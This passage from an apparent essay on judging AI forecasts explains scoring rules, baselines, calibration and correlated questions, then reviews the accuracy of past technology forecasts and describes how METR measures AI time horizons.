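The simplest score for a single-number forecast is the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts missed by 7.1, 20.0, 12.6 and 0.7 points, an average of 10.1. The score should match the kind of number requested. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) explain in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* that absolute error rewards forecasters for stating their median and squared error for stating their mean. For a quantity like AI revenue, where a forecaster may see a small chance of an enormous figure, the mean can be far above the median.

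A forecaster who gives a full probability distribution for a FrontierMath score has in effect answered many yes-or-no questions: will the score be 20% or less, 30% or less, and so on? The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of a result of x or less, y is the actual result, and 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Placing probability close to the outcome gives a better (lower) CRPS, and admitting uncertainty can improve the score. Someone who gave equal chances to FrontierMath scores of 30% and 50% would have a CRPS of 5.0 points. Someone who predicted 50% with certainty would have 9.3, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error.

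Most forecasters state a few quantiles instead of a whole distribution. An 80th percentile, for example, is a value that the outcome should stay below 80% of the time. The quantile loss for a forecast x at level α is:

- α(y − x) if the outcome y is above x
- (1 − α)(x − y) if the outcome is at or below x

If a forecast's 80th percentile is $300 billion and the outcome is $400 billion, the loss is 0.8 × 100 = 80. If the outcome is $200 billion, the loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The loss therefore penalizes a high percentile more for being too low than for being too high by the same amount.

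Interval coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the outcome, and for 80% intervals it should be about 80%. Coverage is easy to understand but also easy to game. A forecaster could answer "between 0% and 100%" on four benchmarks out of five and "exactly 3%" on the fifth, and would reach 80% coverage without saying anything useful. The interval score prevents this by charging for width. For an interval from L to U that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, it is:

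Interval score = (α/2)(U − L) + the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval

In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra forecast the same three companies' annualised revenue for December 2026, which is not yet known. Her median is $110 billion, and her 20th and 80th percentiles, $60 billion and $300 billion, form a 60% interval. If revenue falls inside that interval, her interval score is 0.2 times its width in billions, or 0.2 × 240 = 48. A hypothetical rival with a 60% interval of $90 billion to $130 billion would score 8 if revenue came to $115 billion, but 78 if it came to $200 billion, which is $70 billion above the interval.

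### What a forecast has to beat

An average miss of 10.1 points sounds respectable, but it could be poor if the scores had been easy to predict. A skill score compares the forecast with a baseline:

Skill = 1 − (forecast's score ÷ baseline's score)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that matches the baseline has 0, and one that does worse than the baseline has a negative skill. For example, the median risk-level forecasts have a skill of −0.03 against a baseline that always forecasts 50%.

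For the percentage benchmarks, the obvious baseline is to assume that scores don't change. Using the scores first shown to respondents, this baseline misses by 39.9 points on average, which gives the median forecasts a skill of 0.75. Using the scores updated after o3, it misses by 30.3 points, and the skill of the same forecasts falls to 0.67. Respondents who answered in early December should be scored against the older baseline and those who answered in January against the newer one, because a baseline should use only what a forecaster could have known.

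Even the updated scores are open to dispute. The organisers later refused to count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, which was the best of five attempts. They took 62% as the best valid score at the end of 2024. Using that figure and the overlooked 45% on Cybench gives an average miss of 30.2 points. The skill is again 0.67, but only because the two corrections cancel out.

"No change" is also a weak baseline in a field where almost everyone expects change. On OSWorld, the best score had risen from 12.24% in April 2024 to 24.5% that December. Extending that rise in a straight line gives about 43% by the end of 2025. The median OSWorld forecast has a skill of 0.74 when measured against "no change", but only 0.58 against the straight line. FrontierMath was too new to have a trend to compare against.

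The same respondents did far worse on public concern than a forecast of no change, with a skill score of −4.6. They expected 2%, and the result was 0.625%. Repeating the old figure of 0.38% would have missed by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

Where a prediction market exists, its price is a much harder baseline to beat. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that an AI system had ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction platforms. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasters on the ForecastBench leaderboard with the market price that came with each question. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested.

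Skill scores are better for describing results than for awarding prizes. According to *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019), they are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, so a tournament that awards prizes by skill score may reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Ranks only compare forecasters with one another. Cotra came third in the survey although she had expected revenue of about $17 billion, little better than the median forecast.

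### Equal gaps in points, unequal progress

Each percentage point on a benchmark usually takes more progress to gain near the top of the scale. A rise from 50% to 60% cuts failures from 50 in 100 to 40. A rise from 88% to 98% is also ten points, but it cuts failures from 12 in 100 to 2, a sixfold reduction.

A ten-point rise in the share of tasks solved is larger in log-odds near 100% than near 50%. The odds are the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41 in log-odds, and a rise from 88% to 98% is 1.90.

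| | Forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% (1.99) | 80.9% (1.44) | 7.1 too high | 0.55 too high |
| Cybench | 62% (0.49) | 82% (1.52) | 20.0 too low | 1.03 too low |

The Cybench error was 2.8 times as large as the SWE-bench error in percentage points, but only 1.9 times as large in log-odds. The SWE-bench forecast looks worse in log-odds, where respondents overestimated the year's progress by 44%, compared with 27% in points. They expected a log-odds gain of 1.79 from the 55% they were first shown, and the actual gain was 1.24.

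Log-odds also have a weakness, because they assume that a score of 100% is attainable. If the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified put the real ceiling near 84%, the forecast of 88% was out of reach, and no transformation of the scores can measure how much progress separates it from the result. A forecaster should estimate the ceiling before choosing the scale.

### Dates that have not arrived

A forecast of when something will happen also implies a probability that it will happen by each earlier date, and evaluators can score those probabilities as the dates pass. For example, a forecast that gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035 can receive its first score before 2035.

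Suppose that two forecasters give a milestone these chances of arriving by the end of each year:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast forecaster | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Slow forecaster | 5% | 10% | 15% |

If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2028, the yearly Brier scores add up to 0.35 for the fast forecaster and 0.035 for the slow one. If it arrives in mid-2027, the totals are 0.75 and 1.54. This sum is a coarse version of what Taggart and colleagues call the threshold-weighted CRPS, which applies the CRPS only up to the scoring date. It remains proper over that period, but it does not score either person's predictions for 2029 onwards.

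Medians can also get a partial score. The scorer replaces every date after the scoring date with the scoring date, then takes the absolute error. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from spring 2026, respondents estimated when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If the milestone comes in 2027 and the forecasts are scored at the end of 2029, the superforecasters missed by one year. The experts and the public both missed by two, because 2030 and 2037 both count as 2029, so the score can't yet distinguish between them. Taggart and colleagues prove that no comparable method exists for a mean date, which is a good reason to ask AI forecasters for medians or probabilities instead of an "expected year".

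Scoring AI forecasts only on the milestones reached so far favors forecasters who predict early dates for everything. Taggart and colleagues show a similar bias in a simulation of 10,000 products that eventually fail. After four months, only about 21% had failed. On those cases alone, a forecaster who always predicted failure too early got the best score, ahead of one who had the same information and used it perfectly. Scoring all the products up to a fixed date put the second forecaster ahead.

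A fixed scoring date avoids this, but testers sometimes abandon a benchmark before that date. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) offers scores for cases where observation stops at a random time, provided that the stopping time is independent of the event after adjusting for known factors. This condition fails when testers drop a benchmark after it saturates.

### Calibration plots

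A calibration plot groups forecasts by their stated probability and shows how often the events in each group happened. If 70% of the events given a 70% probability happened, the point for that group lies on the diagonal. For forecasts above 50%, points below the diagonal show overconfidence.

Each group needs many forecasts. If ten independent events each truly have a 70% chance, between four and nine of them will happen about 96% of the time, so a point at 40% or 90% on the plot would not be surprising.

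Good calibration does not make forecasts useful, and the Brier score separates the two qualities. In *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), a paper on weather prediction, the skill against the base rate takes this form:

Skill = (resolution − reliability) ÷ uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared distance from the diagonal, so a smaller value is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much the frequencies in the groups differ from the overall frequency. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency.

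If 50 of 100 benchmarks are beaten within a year, a forecaster who gave each a 50% chance has a resolution of 0 and a skill of 0. A second forecaster gives 80% to 50 benchmarks, of which 40 are beaten, and 20% to the rest, of which 10 are beaten. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a resolution of 0.09, a Brier score of 0.16 and a skill of 0.36. If a third sorts the benchmarks the same way but gives 90% and 10%, the calibration plot shows overconfidence, yet the Brier score is 0.17, still far better than the first forecaster's 0.25. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that judging by calibration can penalise useful forecasts.

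Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor resolution. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a formula that adjusts a forecaster's probabilities based on past results. The formula improved the Brier score of forecasting bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Such a formula can't improve resolution, which requires knowing which events are more likely.

### One surprise, many questions

Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave 906 valid 80% intervals, and about 77% of them contained the result, close to the 80% expected with good calibration. This is weaker evidence of calibration than 906 independent forecasts would provide, because the intervals concern only seven outcomes and one surprise can make many of them miss together. Revenue, for example, grew unexpectedly fast and fell outside 42% of the revenue intervals.

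Even a count of seven outcomes may overstate the evidence, because one development can affect several of them. For example, the o3 announcement raised the best reported scores in both mathematics and programming. A forecaster who had missed the rise of reasoning models would have been wrong about both, but these would not be two independent failures.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r with one another, the effective sample size is:

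Effective number of questions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, the survey's five benchmarks count as 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, independent questions. A hundred questions with r = 0.2 count as 4.8. Adding more questions like these hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent questions cannot exceed 1/r, which is 5 here. Questions about other years, or about technologies that do not depend on the same breakthroughs, add much more.

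These values of r are assumptions, and five results are too few to estimate the true value. The survey's forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench and OSWorld, so a single surprise does not explain all the errors. Still, one good year of forecasting AI benchmarks is closer to passing two or three independent tests than twenty.

Correlation also distorts leaderboards. Paleka and colleagues describe forecasters who bet everything on one scenario. Suppose 20 questions all depend on whether one new training method works, and the chance that it does is 50%. Someone who honestly says 50% to each is certain to get a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who assumes the method works and says 100% to each has an even chance of scoring 0, which is perfect, or 1. That is worse on average, but with hundreds of entrants, some of those at the top will probably be people who gambled this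 way and guessed right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, so there is no sign that a general bet on fast progress improved scores.

### How a score can mislead

Choosing the questions after the outcomes are known is the easiest way to produce a good record, and it can happen without any intention to deceive. Paleka and colleagues examined tests that score an AI model's answers to old questions. A 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 can be in a test set compiled in 2025 only if the answer is no, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. The answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another could be deduced this way. Capability questions have the opposite bias, because if "Will AI do this by 2035?" has already resolved in 2026, the answer is almost always yes.

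Lenient grading is harder to spot because the grader can usually cite the prediction's wording in defense. The State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions every year, predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the US-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. It recorded a hit after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on a web development leaderboard, while acknowledging that this was not overall supremacy. The wording allows that verdict, but a reader who remembers the prediction as "China takes the lead in AI" will think much more came true. The report also records partial hits, and there is no agreed way to score those without stated probabilities.

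Dropping questions can reverse a verdict. In May 2025 the AI Digest survey's organisers expected to void the CBRN question because OpenAI had changed its framework, but they later resolved it Yes. Had they voided it, the mean Brier score on the risk questions would have been 0.141, well below the score for a constant forecast of 50%, and lower is better. They did void the persuasion question, because OpenAI had stopped rating that risk. Taken literally, the question asked whether OpenAI would report a High rating by the end of the year, and it had not. Resolving it No would have brought the mean over four questions to 0.233, also better than a constant 50%. Each of these choices is defensible, so the organisers needed to make them before they knew which would improve the score.

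The person who makes those choices may also be one of the forecasters being scored. Eli Lifland took part in the survey, oversaw its resolution decisions and chose its scoring method. He stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason, and the organisers published their reasoning for each resolution so that others can check it. Cotra graded her own forecasts for 2025, and *AI 2027* was also graded by the people who wrote it. Self-grading costs little, and an author often knows best what a vague sentence meant. For a forecast that will guide an expensive decision, it is worth paying someone who has not seen the stated probabilities to resolve the questions.

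## The accuracy record of technology forecasts outside AI

People were forecasting aircraft, weapons and power stations long before AI benchmarks existed, and others have since checked many of those forecasts. In some checks, experts judge whether a predicted invention appeared. In others, researchers apply a forecasting formula to old price data and compare the output with later prices.

### Predicted inventions

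In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists grade the list, a method that the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving considers reasonable. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, a poor result for innovations that Kahn and Wiener had called very likely.

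About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with about 50% or less in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to the steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing and communication already showed in 1967, which Kahn and Wiener could extend.

Older predictions did no better. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts in the relevant field were no more accurate than other people. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

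Military forecasts have a better reputation. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 statements from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and each statement received at least four grades. A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had built a complete system that passed its tests, offered it for sale, or used it, even experimentally.

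The average grade was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology scored higher. The 38 statements about sensing, command and control, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Part of that gap comes from forecasters who disagreed with each other. One source predicted electromagnetic guns on aircraft and another predicted that there would be none, so at least one of them had to be wrong.

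Kott and Perconti made several choices that probably raised the average. They left out statements too vague to assess, gave partial credit, and accepted a technology that had arrived at any time up to 2020. But they also deleted caveats, which worked against the forecasters by turning "possible if research succeeds" into a flat prediction.

*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a summary for NATO, puts the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. The highest figure in Kott and Perconti's original study, 89%, is the share of statements that pointed to a direction of research that had advanced and was still attracting funding. The 76% figure is more useful, because the 89% can include forecasts of weapons that do not exist.

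The 76% covers only what forecasters predicted. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that emerged but that no one in their sample had predicted, and they consider this a far more serious limitation than the difficulty of grading. An army that read only accurate forecasts in the 1990s could still have been surprised by most of what mattered in 2020.

### Method and time horizon

A forecast that gives a year can be tested more strictly. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

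By this rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues tested, only the horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen. Forecasts based on expert judgement had the largest share of predicted events that eventually happened, whether early or late, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen.

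A follow-up by one of the same researchers does not support the approach suggested above, in which experts choose the events and trend lines supply the dates. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the 30% rule to 423 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and covered population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources as well as technology. The table gives Mullins's results for the five methods with enough forecasts to compare. The second column of percentages is calculated from her counts of events that had happened by the time of the study.

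| Method | Forecasts | Happened on time | Happened at all | Average miss, if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios and gaming | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert judgement | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

Experts' forecasts were the least accurate, both on whether events would happen and on when. The events that did happen came about six years earlier on average than the experts had predicted, so the experts tended to underestimate the pace of progress.

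But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, and some were worded so loosely that the graders doubted they had understood them. For example, the study predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka, introduced in 1942, already fit that description. Success rates also varied widely among documents that used the same method. Among those that used quantitative trends, a NASA study of space technology succeeded 68% of the time, a United Nations population forecast 43%, and a United Nations agricultural forecast 20%. With so few documents, nobody can tell how much of the difference between methods is due to the subject or the forecasters' skill.

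Mullins also concluded that every method beats an uninformed guess, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. Her figures support this for trends, models and scenarios, but not for expert judgement, which succeeded 17% of the time. Her test could only detect methods that were clearly worse than guessing, so although it didn't show that expert judgement was worse, it couldn't show that it was better.

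The two studies also have conflicting findings on how the horizon affects accuracy. Mullins found success rates of about a third for forecasts of exactly ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. But the 30% rule is more lenient at longer horizons, since a ten-year forecast can miss by three years and still count as a success, while a 30-year forecast can miss by nine. Similar success rates would therefore be expected if errors grow in proportion to the horizon, and they don't show that distant events are as easy to date as near ones.

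Different grading rules explain much of the gap between 14% and 76%. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a drone would do a certain job by 2020, and the drone arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that forecast as entirely true, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the drone arrived before mid-2012, the earliest date they would accept. In Mullins' sample, 36% of the forecasts came true on time and 56% came true at some point.

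### Hindcasts of falling costs

Price records avoid most disputes about grading. They also allow hindcasts, in which a researcher gives a formula only the data available at a past date and compares its forecast with later prices. The two best-known formulas are:

- Moore's law in its general form: a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year.
- Wright's law, from 1936: cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

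*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas for predicting costs on data from 62 technologies. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. A later paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate, and the two formulas' errors were usually similar in direction and size.

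If each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, and production doubles every three years, then the cost falls by 20% every three years, a constant rate of decline, as in Moore's law. The two formulas give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. When they agree, a forecaster learns very little from checking the second one.

Forecasters need to know how far to trust a formula, as well as which one is best. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how large the errors of Moore's law should be at each forecast horizon, then checked the answer against thousands of hindcasts.

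They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. In the simplest version, each year's shock is independent of the others. Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so the effect of a bad year persists.

The forecaster does not know μ and estimates it as the average of the last m yearly changes. The forecast for h years ahead is today's log cost plus h times that estimate. It can go wrong for two reasons:

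- New shocks arrive in each of the h years. Each has variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so they contribute hK².
- The estimated drift is off. An average of m changes has variance K²/m. Multiplying the estimate by h multiplies its variance by h², which contributes h²K²/m.

The new shocks lie in the future and the estimate depends only on the past, so the two contributions are independent and can be added:

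Error variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

With six yearly changes of data (m = 6), the term in brackets is 1 + 1/6 = 1.17 for a forecast one year ahead and 5 + 25/6 = 9.17 for one five years ahead. The variance at five years is therefore 7.9 times as large, and the typical error, its square root, is about 2.8 times as large.

The next table applies the formula to price forecasts for a technology whose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.15, which is Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar modules. A factor of 1.57 means that the actual price is the forecast multiplied or divided by 1.57 if the error is one standard deviation.

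| Years ahead | Typical error with 6 yearly changes | Typical error with 30 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 times | 1.16 times |
| 5 | 1.57 times | 1.44 times |
| 10 | 2.17 times | 1.73 times |
| 20 | 4.04 times | 2.38 times |

A longer history of past data hardly improves a one-year forecast, but it improves a 20-year forecast a lot. When the forecast horizon is short compared with the history, most of the error comes from new shocks, and it grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. Once the horizon is longer than the history, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the trend itself, and it grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

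### How well the error formula works

Farmer and Lafond made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead for 53 technologies, basing each on only five yearly changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts for products as different as transistors, polyester and beer. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would have been if yearly shocks were independent.

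The reason appears to be that shocks persist, so a good year tends to follow a good year. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this, and their predicted errors then closely matched the observed ones at nearly every horizon. The parameter raises the predicted five-year error in the example from 2.8 to about 3.6 times the one-year error, although their approximation is rough for such short histories. The match is less impressive than it sounds because they chose the parameter's value, 0.63, to fit the observed errors. A direct estimate from the price series gave 0.25, which did not fit well.

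Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules shows why the correction matters. In 2013 a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year. If that trend continued, the price would be about $0.15 in 2030. They put the chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than in 2013 at about 5%. A forecaster who ignored the runs of good and bad years and treated the shocks as independent would have put it at about 1%, and so been much too sure that the price would fall.

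The sample also favours technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 price series and dropped 13 that did not show a statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. They judged this from the whole series, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The test therefore measures how well a trend predicts the cost of a technology that turned out to improve. The database also excludes inventions that never reached the market, because they have no price series. Farmer and Lafond report that the results change little when they leave out other data, but leaving out data cannot correct for the missing failures.

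### Experts against formulas

Meng and colleagues (2021) compared formulas with experts on the same questions about energy technologies, which the separate studies of inventions and prices could not do. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that projections based on experience curves, the curves that Wright's law produces, were more accurate than expert elicitations, in which specialists state the costs they expect. Costs mostly fell further than either method had forecast.

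According to *Clean technology cost projections*, recent studies have found that many of the projections used in energy planning are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress too. Farmer and Lafond cite decades of forecasts of US nuclear costs that were too low by roughly a factor of three, and their own trend forecasts were slightly too optimistic more than about 11 years ahead. The 2022 tournament forecasts were also too optimistic about green hydrogen. In the larger collections, both Fye and colleagues and Mullins found that events were about as likely to come early as late. Meng and colleagues studied a small group of technologies that shared the same subsidies and growing markets, so the forecast errors show how one surprise can affect many questions.

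Experts can still help forecast costs if they are asked about a technology's design instead of its future price. The geothermal paper describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked specialists to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each site needs its own design. They then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. Wide ranges can pass this test easily, but the method is sensible because engineers know more about design than about prices decades ahead.

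Forecasting with a formula also takes judgement. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen, found that defensible models gave materially different cost projections even when they assumed the same rate of learning. For example, a forecaster has to assume either that experience in one country lowers costs everywhere or that it lowers them only there, before any data can settle which is right.

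### What the record cannot settle

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) looked for evidence about forecasts at least ten years ahead. He reviewed the studies by Albright, by Fye and colleagues, and by Kott and Perconti, along with the Mullins study, which he had commissioned, and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

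Vague wording is one reason old forecasts are hard to judge. Some were precise, such as a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But a 1964 forecast was only that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess.

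Even precise forecasts can be hard to check decades later. Mullins had 761 forecasts that were specific enough to assess, but she could establish the outcome of only 435. Of those, 22% required no interpretation. If all the unchecked forecasts had failed, the overall success rate would be 20%. If all had succeeded, it would be 63%. The true rate is probably far from both extremes, but the range is much wider than the differences between most of the methods in her table.

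Old technology forecasts almost never gave probabilities. The forecasters wrote "likely" or nothing at all, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or draw a calibration plot for them. The closest thing to an exception is a study by Philip Tetlock, who asked experts on politics and economics for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, with carefully worded answers. But when he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due.

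It is also hard to know how difficult the questions were. Kott and Perconti cite a 1981 study of mental health care in which 13 of 18 forecasts about the next 30 years (72%) were right. Half of the forecasts said that something would happen and half that it would not. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in 20, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence of skill. Muehlhauser is not convinced by the random-guess baselines of Fye and colleagues or Mullins. Mullins' 21% baseline, for instance, depends on her assumption that a guesser would be equally likely to pick any horizon from 1 to 36 years.

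Finally, few of the forecasters had much reason to be accurate. Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. Forecasters who expect their forecasts to be scored might be more accurate, but too few long-range forecasts have been scored to know.

### What should carry over to AI

The most useful lesson for judging AI forecasts is to start with the trend. Forecasts based on quantitative trends were the most accurate on timing in both collections of dated forecasts, and formulas predicted energy costs better than experts did. The cost evidence is stronger because it comes from thousands of hindcasts and depends little on a grader's judgement. This doesn't show that trends are always right, but an expert who expects AI to depart from one should be able to explain why.

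Errors should also grow in the same way for AI forecasts, because the pattern comes from a short history and an uncertain trend, not from anything specific to chemicals or solar panels. Many AI benchmarks have only a few years of data. When a forecast uses three yearly changes to predict ten years ahead, about three-quarters of the error variance comes from not knowing the trend. More precise scores for the latest models would do little to reduce that part of the error.

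Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable. Among their 53 technologies, K was roughly three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. If AI followed this pattern, a five-year forecast based on six yearly changes would typically be wrong by two to three years' worth of progress. That error is small in absolute terms for a technology that improves by 10% a year, but where a measure doubles several times a year, it can be the difference between a system that handles an hour's work and one that handles a month's.

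There are good reasons to doubt that the formula's exact numbers apply to AI. The formula describes costs, which have no lower limit on a logarithmic scale and usually keep the same meaning for decades. A benchmark score has a maximum, and testers may correct or abandon the benchmark. Farmer and Lafond had trouble even with television sets, because quality improved so much that prices from different decades were not for comparable products. AI developers' spending on computing power may also slow for reasons that past scores do not reflect, and AI systems that help with AI research could speed up progress.

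Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computers or information technology were more accurate than others, but it is hard to tell how far this applies to AI. If Albright is right that steady trends made the difference, the advantage should extend to AI capabilities that have a steady measured trend, such as performance on a stable set of programming tasks, but not to capabilities that nobody measures. This is a guess, because Fye and colleagues could not explain the pattern from their data, and Kott and Perconti consider the reasons far from obvious.

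Forecasts of AI's effects probably deserve less trust than forecasts of its capabilities, because they have to be right about deployment as well as capability. Wise found the same difference for technology in general. In Mullins' sample, forecasts about the economy had the lowest success rate of any subject, with 17 successes out of 91. More than half of these forecasts used scenarios, one of the less accurate methods, so the subject may not fully explain the low rate.

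The direction of past errors should not be applied to AI forecasts, because it differs from one technology to another. The overall success rate should not be used as the probability that a new forecast will come true. Someone could cite 76% to support a 20-year AI forecast or 14% to dismiss it, but both figures depend too much on which forecasts the researchers chose and how late a prediction could come true and still count as correct.

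## Testing extrapolations of AI trends

The record of other technologies is a good reason to start an AI forecast from a trend, but the forecaster still has to decide which trend to extend and how much of its history to use. In early 2025, a forecaster who extended METR's measurements of AI programming ability by a year could have predicted about 3 hours or about 14 hours, depending on which models and tasks they included. The measured value was about 12 hours.

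### The procedure

A forecaster can test an extrapolation before relying on it:

1. Choose a measure that represents the capability and that testers will still be using on the forecast date.
2. Transform the measure so that steady progress gives a roughly straight line.
3. Set a cut-off date and hold back all later results.
4. Fit a line to the earlier results and use it to predict the later ones.
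5. Compare the errors with those of a baseline such as "no change".
6. Fit the line again to all the data, extend it to the forecast date and state an interval.

The right transformation depends on the measure. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, while percentage scores usually need log-odds. Todd blames some of his underestimates on neglecting this. In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like one from 10% to 12%. He forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, for the end of 2026, but AI systems reached 53% a year before that.

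A good fit does not show that a trend will last. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, found that exponential growth explained at least 96% of the variation in its series. But it also notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks very similar to an exponential, so the good fit does not rule out a plateau.

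The held-back results should come from the latest models. If the forecaster holds back a random selection instead, the trend line only has to fill gaps between the models used to fit it, which is much easier than predicting the next one. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, applies the stricter test to METR's data by fitting the trend to models released before coding agents changed the market and comparing its predictions with later models. According to the paper, this tests how well the earlier trend tracked later results but cannot validate its future path.

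The same paper gets its intervals by refitting the line to 10,000 random resamples of the models and reporting the middle 90% of the results. These intervals account for chance in which models companies released, but not for errors in METR's tasks or any future change in the trend, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Each point in METR's series takes several steps to produce.

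The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four files, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

**Human times.** METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours (√(2 × 8)) rather than the arithmetic mean of five. When METR has no usable human time, it relies on an expert's estimate.

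**AI attempts.** Each AI system tries each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

**The curve.** METR then fits a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates for each AI system. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a system with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

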